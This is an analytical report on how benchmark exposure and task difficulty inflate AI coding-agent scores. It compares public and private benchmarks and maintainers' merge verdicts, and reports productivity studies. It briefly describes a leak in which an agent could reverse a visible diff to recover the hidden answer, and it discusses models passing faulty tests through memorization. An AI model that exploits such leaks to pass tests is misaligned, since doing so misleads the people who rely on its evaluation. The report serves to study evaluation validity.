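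According to InfoQ's *Ramp Builds Internal Coding Agent That Powers 30% of Engineering Pull Requests* (2026), Ramp's in-house agent, Inspect, has the same access to the development environment as the company's engineers and accounts for 30% of the changes merged in Ramp's main repositories. That figure measures how much the agent is used, so it can't be compared with a resolve rate. Ramp now takes applications from outsiders who want to use Inspect, so it benefits from a reputation for expertise in coding agents.

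Turing's *SDLC Benchmark & RL* advertises tasks that would take a person 10 to 20 hours and use private company data, including code, email, PDFs and spreadsheets. It also promotes reinforcement learning environments where AI developers can train models. If models do badly on Turing's test, developers have more reason to buy training material from companies like Turing. Specific Labs has a similar interest, since a large gap between public and private scores makes its licensed code more valuable.

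Cognition, which sells coding agents, built the Frontier Code benchmark because it found that other benchmarks rewarded code that passed tests but wouldn't last in a real codebase. *Working at the frontier*, Anthropic's customer story about Cognition, presents Claude Fable 5 as meeting that standard, but Anthropic has an interest in publishing stories where its models do well.

The larger companies also have a stake in the results. IBM makes one of the two small models that Finkler and colleagues trained on private code, and the study's findings support the case for customizing such models. Meta uses its tests to compare models and tools for its own engineers, so it has a reason to want accurate results. But it also develops AI models that compete with the five it tested on Harvest.

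A vendor that finds no difference between scores on public and private code has little reason to publish that result, so the published tests may exaggerate the typical gap even if each one is accurate.

### Higher scores on private code

Opus 4.6 solved 58.2% of Harvest but only 51.9% of SWE-Bench Pro's public set. The table compares the three models with scores on both, using Scale's results for the public set.

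| Model | SWE-Bench Pro, public set (%) | Harvest (%) | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 46.1 | 57.1 | +11.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 51.9 | 58.2 | +6.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 59.1 | 57.1 | −2.0 |

Models don't always score lower on private code, but we can infer little from these differences about the effect of privacy itself. Each difference has a margin of error of about 9 points, so only Gemini's is too large to attribute easily to chance. The harnesses also differ, and OpenAI considers about 30% of the public tasks broken, which probably lowered the public scores.

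The tasks also differ in ways that favor higher scores on Harvest. SWE-Bench Pro leaves out the smallest changes, while Harvest contains only work that an engineer could request in one message and that led to a merged change. Even if exposure raised a model's score on the public set by 10 points, easier tasks could have raised its Harvest score by more.

Comparing different benchmarks can also make models' scores look far worse on private code. Fable 5.1 scores about 99% on the revised public set of SWE-Bench Pro and 38.8% on Real-SWE, a gap of about 60 points. Remembered solutions probably explain very little of that gap. An agent that can repair one open-source project from a detailed description may still struggle to connect an invoice service, a tax service and a ledger from a short one. Whether a model appears to do better or worse on private code can therefore depend on whether the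 private test is Harvest or Real-SWE.

### What secrecy costs

Keeping tests secret limits their exposure, but outsiders then can't check them. Specific Labs published the full request for the tax-billing task, but not the code or the tests, so readers can't judge whether the details it left out were really easy to discover. Ganhotra wants every leaderboard to disclose audit results, any hidden requirements that the tests assume, checks for leaked answers, and a second score that excludes faulty tasks.

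A company can publish much of the evidence that its tasks are realistic without revealing its code. Lu and colleagues had 28 of their 56 private tasks reviewed by four engineers who had written the original code, with two reviewers for each task. The engineers accepted the task description in all 52 reviews that reached that step, and rated it an exact match for the original work in 84.6% of them. This wasn't an independent audit, because the engineers worked on the company's own repository, but it is better evidence than an unsupported claim that the tasks are realistic.

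Harvest may leak answers to the agent, and only Meta can investigate this. REAP creates each task by removing the engineers' solution from the current code. Jha and colleagues warn that a tool for viewing local changes could show the agent this removal, which the agent could reverse to get the answer. The public containers of SWE-Bench Pro had a similar fault, but outsiders could find it by looking through the agents' runs.

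Tests on private code also tend to be small, because each task needs permission from the code's owner and a working copy of internal tools. The three tests whose scores open this section have 132, 56 and 10 private tasks, and two of them use code from only one company.

Private tasks may not stay unseen either. Testing a model through its developer's service exposes the tasks to that developer, as with Scale's commercial set, and the models in Real-SWE come from seven developers. Tasks taken from AI coding sessions, as in Harvest, were exposed earlier, because an AI assistant received the request and helped write the solution before the benchmark existed.

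Companies also sell private code for training. *CIDR* (Savenkov, 2026) describes 4,687 proprietary repositories that the data company Fermatix AI offers under a restricted license. The collection includes the repositories' histories and about 441,000 pull requests, the raw material for tasks like those in SWE-bench. A business that licenses its code to a benchmark developer could license the same code to a company like Fermatix, unless a contract prevents it.

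Exposure can happen even when a company trains a model on its own code. Finkler and colleagues found that test results were too optimistic when the training data included other parts of the files used for testing. The results matched developers' experience of writing new code only after the team excluded those files from training entirely.

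## Ways to separate exposure from difficulty

Companies' own tests differ from public benchmarks in too many ways for the gap in scores to show how much exposure matters. Measuring the effect of exposure requires tasks that are as hard as the public ones but that the model can't have seen. Researchers have tried four ways to get such tasks, and the main problem each time is making them equally hard.

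### Subtracting a matched control

A matched control is a set of unexposed tasks chosen to be as hard as the public ones. A tester runs one model on both sets with the same harness, limits and grading, and subtracts:

exposure effect ≈ public score − matched-control score

The subtraction measures, in points, the combined effect of every way exposure can raise a score, but it doesn't show how much each contributed. A model may remember a whole fix or only which file the fix changed, or its developer may have tuned the harness on the public tasks. Recall and file-naming tests detect only what a model reveals when prompted, and they don't show whether that information raised its score.

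The result also depends on where the control tasks come from. If they come from the same repositories as the public tasks, the model's familiarity with that code raises both scores and cancels out in the comparison. If they come from unfamiliar repositories, the familiarity counts as part of the exposure effect.

Comparing two models helps separate exposure from difficulty when the public and control sets aren't equally hard. If the control set is harder by *D* points, the gap between each model's public and control scores is its own exposure effect plus *D*, so subtracting one model's gap from the other's removes *D*. This works best if one of the models came out before the benchmark and can't have trained on the released tasks.

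| Model | Public score (%) | Control score (%) | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older, released before the benchmark | 50 | 44 | 6 |
| Newer, released after it | 62 | 47 | 15 |

The newer model scores 15 points lower on the unseen control tasks than on the public tasks, and the older model scores 6 points lower. The older model's drop suggests that the control tasks are harder, so the estimated exposure effect is 9 points rather than the 15 that the newer model's scores alone would give. The newer model leads the older one by 12 points on the public tasks but by only 3 on the control tasks.

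This assumes that harder tasks lower both models' scores by the same number of points, which is less plausible when their scores are far apart. Suppose the older model had scored 10% and 8%. Subtracting its 2-point gap gives an exposure effect of 13 points. But those 2 points are a fifth of the older model's score. If harder tasks also lowered the newer model's score by a fifth, it would score about 50% on the control without any exposure, and the exposure effect would be only about 3 points. The comparison also fails if both models are equally exposed, because their exposure effects then cancel out along with *D*.

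Measuring small effects takes many tasks. With 500 tasks in each set and scores near 50%, the margin of error on the gap between one model's two scores is about 6 points. Cutting it to 4 points takes 1,200 tasks in each set, more than twice as many as SWE-bench Verified has. Comparing models is somewhat easier because they tend to succeed and fail on the same tasks. Jarmak explains that analyzing the differences task by task gives a narrower margin than treating the scores as independent.

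The table summarizes the four kinds of control.

| Control tasks | What stays the same | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| unreleased mirror of the benchmark | subject, style and intended difficulty | the new tasks turn out easier or harder |
| tasks newer than the model | source and format | recent tasks differ from old ones, and soon stop being new |
| new tasks written for known repositories | the code | invented requests differ from real ones |
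| rewritten public tasks | the fault and the tests | the model recognizes the task, or the rewriting makes it harder |

### Mirrors of a public benchmark

GSM8k, which OpenAI released in 2021, is a set of 8,500 grade school arithmetic problems. *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (Zhang, Da and colleagues, 2024) describes GSM1k, an unreleased set made to match it. People wrote the new problems without help from language models. Each writer saw three GSM8k problems that took the same number of steps to solve and wrote a new one that also took that many. Other people then solved the new problems without seeing the answers, and the researchers discarded any whose answers differed. They also dropped some problems so that the answers would be about as large as those in GSM8k, which left 1,205 problems.

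They checked the match in three ways:

- Nineteen people tried to pick out the one GSM1k problem among four from GSM8k. They succeeded 21.8% of the time, and guessing would give 20%.
- Fourteen people solved as many problems as they could in 15 minutes. They averaged 4.07 on GSM8k and 4.36 on GSM1k, so the mirror may be slightly easier.
- Two language models trained only on data from before GSM8k's release, GPT-2 and GPT-NeoX-20B, did about equally well on both sets. This is a weak check because both models are poor at arithmetic.

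The worst-affected models scored about 8 points lower on GSM1k than on GSM8k. Nearly all the models in the Phi and Mistral families did worse on GSM1k, while the leading models of the time, including GPT-4, Claude and Gemini, showed little or no drop. Models that assigned a higher probability to the exact text of GSM8k's problems also tended to have larger drops. That suggests memorization, although the relationship was moderate (a squared rank correlation of 0.36).

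The leading models may have had cleaner training data, or they may have been good enough at arithmetic to solve the problems without remembering the answers. Zhang and colleagues lean toward the second explanation because Mistral Large was the only Mistral model whose score didn't drop, and Mistral is unlikely to have cleaned the data for just one model.

Randomly splitting tasks into public and private sets makes it simpler to match their difficulty. *MCP-Atlas* (Bandi, Dumitru and colleagues, 2026) describes 1,000 tasks that test whether a model can find and combine the right tools, such as web search, databases and Slack. Scale AI, which built the benchmark, randomly assigned 500 tasks to a public half and kept the other 500 private, so the two halves can differ in difficulty only by chance.

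Of the 20 models tested, only Kimi K2.5 did better on the private half, by 0.8 points. The largest gap in favor of the public half was 9.6 points. The gap averaged 8.4 points for OpenAI's models, 5.2 for Google's and 4.8 for Anthropic's. Bandi and colleagues treat these gaps as a reason to investigate, not as evidence of memorization.

That caution is justified. For a model that passes 65% of the tasks, chance differences between the halves could alone produce a gap of up to about 6 points. All 20 models were tested on the same split, so if the public half happened to be easier, nearly all of them would score higher on it.

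OpenAI's o3 Pro came out in June 2025, before Scale released the public half, so training on the released tasks can't explain its gap. That gap is at least 7.0 points, since the gaps for OpenAI's six models range from 7.0 to 9.6. If the public half was equally easy for OpenAI's other models, exposure added at most 2.6 points to their public scores. The differences between developers may come from something else, such as how their models handle certain tools.

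### Tasks newer than the model

Testers can use tasks that didn't exist when the model was trained, instead of keeping tasks secret. In *SWE-rebench*, Badertdinov, Golubev and colleagues (2025) describe software that keeps collecting new Python issues and fixes from GitHub and turning them into tasks. They run every model in the same simple harness, five times per task. A developer's stated training cutoff can be hard to verify, so the SWE-rebench leaderboard flags any model released after a task's date.

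Their early results show how the size of the gap can differ between models.

| Model | SWE-bench Verified (%) | SWE-rebench, March–April 2025 (%) | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3, March 2025 version | 39.7 | 21.3 | 18.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3, December 2024 version | 35.2 | 21.9 | 13.3 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 18.1 | 11.2 | 6.9 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 16.0 | 12.2 | 3.8 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 11.3 | 9.3 | 2.0 |

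The two versions of DeepSeek-V3 make the best comparison because they are so similar. The newer one scored 4.5 points higher on SWE-bench Verified but no higher on the new tasks. More exposure to the benchmark could explain this, but so could training that suited the benchmark's tasks. The percentages imply that there were only 105 new tasks, though, so the difference of about 5 points between the two changes in score could be chance.

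Much of each gap probably reflects differences in task quality. GPT-4o's score roughly doubled when people screened out unclear and unfair tasks to make SWE-bench Verified. For SWE-rebench, Badertdinov and colleagues trained a language model to predict the screeners' judgments. It matched their judgments of whether issues were clear 79% of the time, but always giving the more common answer would have matched 80%. It matched their judgments of whether tests were fair 67% of the time. Badertdinov and colleagues acknowledge that some tasks may be impossible to solve from the description, which would lower every model's score.

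Comparing batches from the same source largely avoids this problem. Badertdinov and colleagues also tested models on tasks from January 2025, and only GPT-4.1, released that April, did noticeably worse on the March–April tasks, falling from 31.1% to 26.7%. Four models from before 2025, which can't have seen either batch, scored an average of 1.9 points higher on the later one, so the later tasks were probably no harder. GPT-4.1 therefore did about 6 points worse than expected. Exposure to the January tasks could explain this, but the margin of error on GPT-4.1's drop alone is roughly 10 points.

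The gaps were still large in 2026. The table compares SWE-bench Verified scores, which Steel.dev collected mostly from developers' own announcements, with SWE-rebench (2026) leaderboard results on 57 tasks from February 2026.

| Model | SWE-bench Verified (%) | SWE-rebench, February 2026 (%) | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 80.0 | 64.4 | 15.6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 80.6 | 62.3 | 18.3 |
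| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 79.6 | 60.7 | 18.9 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 80.2 | 54.6 | 25.6 |

These models are practically tied on the public benchmark but almost 10 points apart on the newer tasks. MiniMax M2.5's extra loss could come from more exposure, or from a harness MiniMax had tuned for SWE-bench Verified. It could also be chance, since it is only about six tasks out of 57. The leaderboard's margins of error are much too small for this comparison because they reflect how much a score varies when the same tasks are rerun, not how much it would vary with other tasks. GPT-5.2 also ran at medium reasoning effort, which may have lowered its score on the new tasks.

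With the February batch, SWE-rebench removed an 80-step limit and began telling models the names of functions that the tests call, so that correct solutions wouldn't fail for using other names. Scores from different months therefore aren't directly comparable. According to AI-Radar's *SWE-rebench Leaderboard*, the next update added 110 tasks from March to May 2026. TheWinCentral reports that in results from about June, GPT-5.5 scored 58.9% at medium effort and 62.7% at its highest setting. At medium effort, it solved 51 tasks in all five attempts, compared with 39 for GPT-5.4, so it was also more reliable than GPT-5.4 on recent tasks.

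*SWE-bench-Live*, another collection of recent issues, helps separate familiar repositories from unfamiliar ones. *SWE-bench Goes Live!* (2025) reports that the same agents scored much lower on these issues than on SWE-bench with identical settings. The best agent resolved 22.96% of the new tasks from repositories that SWE-bench also uses, and 18.89% of those from other repositories. The latter are smaller, averaging 68,000 lines of code compared with 223,000, so one might expect their tasks to be easier. The 4-point difference may therefore reflect familiarity with the old repositories or tuning for them. But repository size is a crude measure of difficulty, and the agents date from early 2025.

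Using new tasks can also make exposure look more important than it is. A new task may depend on a library version released after the model's training ended. The model then loses points because its knowledge is out of date, not because it hasn't memorized the answer. Companies that use recent libraries will have the same problem, but it isn't evidence of inflated benchmark scores.

New tasks also don't stay new. By June 2026, Nebius, the company behind SWE-rebench, had published 860 of the leaderboard's tasks (Andriushchenko, 2026, *SWE-rebench leaderboard*). Models released after that may have trained on them. Nebius has also released 21,336 similar tasks specifically for training agents. A model trained on these could get better at SWE-rebench's new tasks without having seen them, which would shrink the gap between its SWE-bench Verified and SWE-rebench scores even if it had memorized much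 of SWE-bench Verified.

### New tasks for known repositories

A tester who wants to keep the code the same can write a new task for an existing public project. The model may have been trained on the project's code, but not on a fix that nobody had written yet. *DeepSWE*, from the data company Datacurve, takes this approach with 113 tasks from 91 repositories in five programming languages.

Sources disagree about where the code in DeepSWE's tasks comes from. According to the DeepLearning.AI article *Agentic Tests Beyond the Bug Hunt*, the tasks draw on private code bases, but Datacurve's *DeepSWE* page describes "active open-source repositories". The article's own example also comes from the public GitHub repository for the programming language ABS. DeepSWE therefore tests new work on public code, and its results are not evidence about private code.

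In the ABS task, the agent has to add a step size to the notation for taking part of a list, so that `value[start:end:step]` can select, for example, every second item. Datacurve had people write the tasks and tests, and it never submitted the solutions to the original projects, as *SWE-at-Scale* (2026) also notes. The tests check the program's behavior and accept any internal names, which avoids a fault that Datacurve reported in its audit of SWE-Bench Pro.

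A model can still use what it remembers from elsewhere. Python has long had the same notation, so knowing how Python handles negative steps helps a model with the ABS task. What it remembers would help less with a task based on a company's own billing rules.

DeepSWE scores leave room for improvement. Datacurve's leaderboard listed Claude Fable 5 at 70% and GPT-5.5 at 67% in June 2026, when the Hacker News user theanonymousone (2026) shared it in *DeepSWE Benchmark updated with GLM 5.2 and updated results for other models*. LLM Reference's *DeepSWE 1.1* lists a higher, self-reported score from October, 79.0% for Meta's Muse Wonder. According to Epoch AI, each leaderboard entry covers four runs of every task, and the agents have no internet access.

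On SWE-bench Verified, by contrast, Claude Opus 5 scored 97.0% and GPT-5.6 Sol 96.2% by September 2026, according to the testing company Vals AI. DeepSWE and SWE-bench Verified both use mini-swe-agent, so the harness explains less of this gap than of many others. But the top models differ between the two benchmarks, and DeepSWE's tasks are much longer, which could explain the whole gap. DeepSWE's solutions take about 5.5 times as many lines of code as those in SWE-Bench Pro, which are much longer than most fixes in SWE-bench Verified.

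One way to separate exposure from difficulty is to write new tasks that match the old ones in size and clarity. For Django, that could mean 200 new bugs that take an engineer as long to fix as the Django bugs in SWE-bench Verified. If a model scored lower on the new bugs, the gap would mostly reflect its memory of the old ones. Nobody has published such a set, and it would be expensive because people would have to write the bugs and others would have to time themselves fixing them.

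DeepSWE can't serve as an unexposed control for long. Datacurve hides the reference solutions from agents during a run, but anyone can download them with the tasks. Muse Wonder came out after the solutions were released, so unlike earlier models, it could have been trained on them.

### Rewritten public tasks

Rewriting a public task takes less work than writing a new one. The rewrite keeps the fault and the tests but changes the wording and sometimes the names in the code. In arithmetic, a program can produce endless variants of a problem by changing the numbers. Zhang and colleagues point out that such variants cover only a tiny part of what a new set of problems could.

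In one example for code, Chen and colleagues disguised repositories. Scores fell by 6 to 14 points, while rewording the issues alone made little difference. The models seem to have relied more on familiar names in the code than on the exact text of an issue.

These drops could understate the effect of exposure, since a model may still recognize a disguised Django bug. They could also overstate it if the disguise makes the code harder for any model to read. Chen and colleagues checked for this second problem with 110 tasks newer than one of their models. The disguise didn't change that model's score, but the model solved only 19 of the tasks, too few to rule out a modest effect.

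A control is even more important when the rewritten requests are shorter. Suppose a tester turns detailed GitHub issues into two-line chat messages like those developers send to a coding assistant. This hides the familiar wording, but it also removes information the model needs. The tester can estimate the effect of the missing information by rewriting private tasks in the same way. If a model loses 20 points on the public tasks and 8 on the private ones, about 12 points may be due to exposure. But if the public issues were more detailed to begin with, the rewriting removed more from them, and the missing information also accounts for part of those 12 points.

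### The size of the effect in current models

For SWE-bench Verified, exposure probably added 3 to somewhat over 10 points to the scores of leading models from 2025 and early 2026. The low end is the drop Wu and colleagues found for Claude 4 and GPT-5 after correcting for difficulty. The high end comes from the disguised repositories, where models also lost the benefit of familiar code. The gaps of 16 to 26 points between SWE-bench Verified and SWE-rebench also reflect differences in task quality and harness. This range is a judgment based on imperfect comparisons, and none of the studies measured the effect directly with a well-matched control.

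The effect could be larger for the newest models. Claude Opus 5 scored 97%, failing only 15 of the 500 tasks, so it must have passed at least 67 of the 82 that OpenAI's audit found faulty. Those 67 tasks make up 13% of the benchmark. Most of the faulty tasks require details or features that their descriptions leave out. A model that had never seen the fixes would have trouble passing so many, even if it guessed some of the missing details from the surrounding code and OpenAI judged some tasks too harshly.

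The arithmetic results suggest that exposure matters less as models improve. A better model fails fewer tasks, so remembering them helps it less. Suppose a model remembers something useful about 60% of the tasks, and this lets it solve half of those it would otherwise fail. If it can solve 40% of the tasks without help, exposure adds 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.5, or 18 points. If it can solve 80%, exposure adds only 6. But better models may also remember more, and a model cannot work out from skill alone which function name a hidden test requires. The small drops on GSM1k are therefore weak evidence about benchmarks with faulty tests.

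The answer to a GSM8k arithmetic problem is a single number, which is easier to memorize than a 100-line change across four files in a repository. But arithmetic has no equivalent of knowing Django's layout, and the lack of that familiarity may account for much of the drop in scores on private code. GSM1k therefore can't show how far a model's score will drop on a company's code.

MCP-Atlas is closer to software engineering, because agents have to choose tools and act in several steps. But its tasks end in a written answer about facts the tools return, while a coding agent has to change a program without breaking it, so we can't infer from MCP-Atlas's gaps of up to 9.6 points what to expect on SWE-Bench Pro.

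But its random split would work well for code. If Scale had randomly divided each SWE-Bench Pro repository's tasks between a public and a private half, both halves would have had the same languages, the same familiar code and nearly the same difficulty. The unused held-out set can't provide as clean a comparison because its tasks come from other repositories.

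## From passing tests to changes that a team accepts and uses

A private benchmark with sound tests and no exposure would still measure only whether a model's code passes tests. Teams also care whether the code is readable, fits the project's design, and comes with documentation, and how much work it will cause later. In the hotel-booking example, a model could fix the count of nights with 80 lines of its own calendar code instead of subtracting two dates. That patch would pass every test, but a maintainer would probably reject it because someone would have to maintain those 80 lines.

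Benchmarks also leave out the discussion around a change. OpenAI notes that the pull requests behind these tasks often came out of long exchanges between maintainers and contributors. If a developer's first version duplicates existing code, a reviewer points it out and the developer revises it, but an agent on a benchmark submits once and gets no reviewer feedback.

### Maintainers' verdicts on patches that passed

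In March 2026, METR published a study in which maintainers judged AI patches that had passed SWE-bench Verified's tests. Four maintainers from the Python projects scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest reviewed 296 patches by five models, the newest of which was Claude Sonnet 4.5. The patches covered 95 of the benchmark's 500 tasks. An earlier METR study had used only 18 tasks and one model, with METR's own staff as reviewers.

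The maintainers worked on GitHub as usual, and METR didn't tell them who wrote each patch. They accepted each patch or requested changes, and gave a reason. They couldn't run the project's automatic checks, because the patches applied to old versions of the code. METR also asked them to overlook missing tests, which made the review easier to pass than a real one.

Reviewers' decisions vary, so METR mixed in 47 human-written patches that the projects had already merged. The maintainers accepted only 68% of these. METR divided each model's merge rate by that figure, so a merge rate of 34% becomes an adjusted rate of 50%.

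On average, the models' merge rates were 35 percentage points lower than their resolve rates, or 24 points lower after the adjustment. These gaps imply that the models passed the tests on about 58% of tasks and that the maintainers would have merged their patches on about 23%, or 33% after the adjustment.

The size of the gap is uncertain. With only 47 human patches, the 68% has a margin of error of about 13 points, which METR's margins don't include. The adjusted gap would be about 16 points if the true figure were 55%, and about 30 points if it were 81%. The gap also varied by project, from 18 points for scikit-learn to 43 for pytest. Pytest had only one reviewer, so we can't tell whether its larger gap reflects the project's standards or that reviewer's strictness.

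The human patches had an advantage because they had already gone through review before the projects merged them. The maintainers still refused a third of them, but they rated about 85% of the human patches as at least four-fifths of the way to a change they would merge, so many of the refusals were probably about finishing touches.

Maintainers refused some AI patches that the tests had wrongly accepted, because they didn't fix the problem. Other patches broke code elsewhere in the project or were poorly written, for example wordy or ignoring the project's standards. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests much more often than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but more of its passing patches didn't work. Claude Opus 4 failed fewer tests than 3.7 Sonnet, but maintainers refused many of the extra passing patches for poor quality. Sonnet 4.5 improved mainly by writing better code, while GPT-5's code quality was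 well below that of the Anthropic models.

METR also converted the results into time horizons. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes 50% of the time.

| Model | Horizon if tests decide (minutes) | Horizon if maintainers decide (minutes) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 4 | 2 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 31 | 6 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 35 | 4 |
| GPT-5 | 39 | 2 |
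| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 50 | 8 |

METR is confident that the tests overstate the horizon by a lot, but not about the exact numbers, because the benchmark's tasks vary too little in length. The last column shows little sign of steady progress. Entropic Thoughts' *Are LLMs not getting better?* looks at the merge rates alone and questions whether they rose at all. METR estimated that merge rates grew 9.6 points a year more slowly than test scores. That difference shrinks to 4.1 points (standard error 12.1) among models that were the best available at release. Five models are too few to settle the question.

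METR expects that better instructions and feedback would solve many of the quality problems, and it doesn't conclude that agents are unable to write acceptable code.

The study covers well-known public projects, whose conventions the models had probably learned in training. Passing the tests may be an even weaker sign that a team would accept a change on private code, where the quality check that Lu and colleagues used rejected a larger share of the passing solutions.

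### Stricter and looser reviewers

Cognition's FrontierCode benchmark is meant to score code by a maintainer's standards. According to The Context's *FrontierCode* (2026), it grades correctness, test quality, style, use of the project's conventions, and whether the change stays within the scope of the task. Hyrax's *FrontierCode* (2026) reports that more than 20 maintainers from 36 repositories helped to build it, and that the best score in June 2026 was 13.4%, by Claude Opus 4.8. That score is for the benchmark's hardest subset, so Hyrax's conclusion that maintainers would reject 86.6% of AI pull requests doesn't apply to ordinary work. Developers have released stronger models since June 2026.

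Some maintainers have seen AI contributions clearly improve. Miguel de Icaza, who maintains SwiftTerm, a library for building terminal programs, estimates that about 80% of the pull requests it receives involve AI. In *What Maintaining SwiftTerm Taught Me About AI Contributions* (2026), he writes that AI fixes went from wrong or superficial to roughly right within about a year. This is one person's impression, but it covers newer models than METR's study does.

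Maintainers can also refuse code for reasons unrelated to its quality. In *An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests*, Vanderose (2026) examined contributions that maintainers had flagged as low-quality AI output. Maintainers rarely merged them and typically closed them within three days, mostly without giving a reason. The reasons they did give ranged from code that wouldn't build to a feeling that it looked like AI. The study covers only flagged contributions, so it doesn't show how often maintainers reject AI code in general. But it suggests that a project's acceptance rate could fall because its maintainers have grown suspicious, even if the code improves.

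Acceptance can also rise because reviewers look less closely. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) analyzed 224 organizations with AI projects. By June 2026, human reviewers wrote 36% as many comments per thousand lines on changes made with AI as they had on all changes in early 2024. For changes without detectable AI use, the figure was 46%. *Does Working with AI Agents Change How Developers Code, Test, and Review?* (Awan, 2026) also found that reviews became faster, less detailed and more permissive after developers began working with agents. But reviews changed in the same way in repositories without agents, so the agents may not be the cause.

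Some problems appear only after a team has merged the code. *Who Finishes the Job?* (Barnett, 2026) followed 6,774 merged pull requests by AI agents and 5,044 by people in the same popular open-source repositories. The odds that a change later needed a fix were 1.62 times as high for the agents. If 10% of the human changes needed a fix, for example, about 15% of the agents' changes would. Agents wrote 69.6% of the fixes to their own changes, so the extra upkeep may take people less time than the number of fixes suggests.

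### METR's productivity trials

A merge decision doesn't show whether AI saved time. METR measured this in a randomized trial between February and June 2025. Sixteen experienced open-source developers listed 246 tasks from their own projects, and METR randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI. Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed (95% interval: 2% to 39%). The developers and outside experts had expected AI to save time.

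That result applies to the tools of early 2025. In *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) report on a second trial, which METR began in August 2025. It had 57 developers, ten of them from the first trial, and more than 800 tasks. With AI, tasks took 18% less time for the returning developers (interval from 38% less to 9% more) and 4% less for the new ones (15% less to 9% more).

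METR considers these figures unreliable, mainly because of who took part and which tasks they submitted. More developers than before refused to join because they didn't want to do half of their work without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably put off others. Of those who took part, 30 to 50% said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI.

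Suppose a developer has eight tasks that take five hours each with or without AI, and two that each take 20 hours without it and two hours with it. AI cuts the total from 80 hours to 44. But if the developer submits only the first eight tasks, the trial shows no effect.

METR found other problems too. Some developers left tasks unfinished when they weren't allowed to use AI, and one finished none of those tasks. Developers who worked on something else while an agent ran found it hard to say how long a task had taken. METR believes AI probably saved developers more time in early 2026 than a year before, but regards its data as very weak evidence of how much.

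An outside analysis, *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026), puts the overall speedup in the data at 6%. The estimate rises to about 20% with deliberately AI-favorable assumptions about the missing tasks and developers.

Time per task also doesn't capture changes in what developers choose to do and how well they do it. Some told METR that they took on different tasks when they had an agent, or that their code quality and the amount of testing and documentation changed when they could use AI. In a May 2026 survey, METR therefore asked separately about speed and the value of the work, although it warns that people have trouble answering such questions accurately.

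### A company that doubled its pull requests

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a mid-sized business software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double merged pull requests per engineer within a year. Active developers averaged 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026.

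AI use may not explain all of that growth. When He and colleagues compared developers' output before and after adopting AI with their coworkers' output in the same months, they estimated that AI had raised output by 46% by April 2026. Two other methods gave average increases of only 14% and 18%, neither clearly distinguishable from chance. The researchers think these methods understate an effect that grows with use.

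Developers don't seem to have split their work into smaller pieces, although a target like this encourages it. The median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, and the number of new features and bug fixes grew faster than the number of routine changes. The data can't show whether the extra bug fixes repaired old faults or faults in new AI code.

The company's quality measures also held steady. The share of pull requests that were reverts, which undo an earlier change, fell slightly. This is evidence against a sudden collapse in quality, but the measure misses bugs that developers fix in other ways, bugs that nobody has found yet, and code that will be hard to change later. The number of reverts can also grow while their share stays steady. He et al. estimate that AI use raised the number of reverts per developer by a factor of 1.4, while all pull requests rose by a factor of 1.8.

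Review changed much more. The company's total number of pull requests tripled, but the number of reviewers grew by only half. The share of pull requests reviewed by a person fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from 39% to 21%. Automated AI reviews rose from 19% to 84%. By 2026, merged pull requests had therefore usually received less human scrutiny than those from early 2025.

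Conditions at the company also favored gains from AI. It put no limit on what developers could spend on AI tools, and much of its code was new. Adopting AI raised output by 44% in repositories created since 2022 and by 12% in older ones, though the smaller increase could be due to chance. He and colleagues treat their results as an upper bound for the industry.

### From more code to more software

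In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) examined later steps in getting code to users. They studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub and compared each one who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from a year earlier. They chose controls from the past because many of today's developers use AI without leaving a public trace.

They estimated the combined effect of three generations of tools: autocomplete, agents that work alongside a developer, and agents that work alone. Commits (saved batches of changes) rose by 180%, the number of projects that developers worked on by 50%, and releases (packaged versions published for users) by 30%. Lines of code grew 17-fold, but line count is a poor measure of output.

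The 180% rise in commits and the 30% rise in releases are not quite comparable, because the release figure leaves out agents that work alone. Without those agents, commits rose by about 140%, still far more than releases did. The release figure also covers only developers who had published a release in the 11 weeks before adopting a tool. Releases rose by 29% among people who adopted Claude Code but hardly at all among users of OpenAI's Codex.

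Demirer and colleagues explain the shrinking gains with a model in which each stage of the work combines the output of the previous stage with human effort. If AI multiplies the earlier output by *A* and human effort stays the same, the next stage's output grows by a factor of

[*θA*^*ρ* + (1 − *θ*)]^(1/*ρ*)

Here *θ* measures how much the next stage depends on the earlier output, and *ρ* measures how easily that output can replace human effort. Their estimates correspond to a *ρ* of −3, which means the output is a poor substitute for human effort. If *θ* is 0.5, doubling the amount of code raises the number of finished changes by 21%, and even unlimited code raises it by only 26%. The researchers chose *ρ* to fit the pattern they observed, so the model is a possible explanation of that pattern, not separate evidence for it. The model also assumes that human effort stays fixed, but the company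 in the study by He and colleagues partly overcame this limit by handing reviews to AI.

In *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, Chen and Stratton (2026) analyzed data from 718 companies and found more direct signs of a bottleneck. AI agents made developers more productive at coding, but reviews took longer and more changes needed revision, so only part of the gain reached the companies' software output.

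Demirer and colleagues counted releases only in public repositories, so they missed most companies' internal software. Many online services also update continuously without formal releases, and some releases contain more improvements than others. The researchers therefore also checked four app marketplaces. They found more new apps, but people's total use of new apps in the first three months after launch hadn't grown in any of the four. The extra apps may be poor, or users may need longer to find them.

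### Why field results can be better or worse than a score

The table sets the studies side by side.

| Study | What it measures | Result | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR, maintainers | whether a maintainer would merge a first attempt | 24 points below the test score | revision after feedback, later upkeep |
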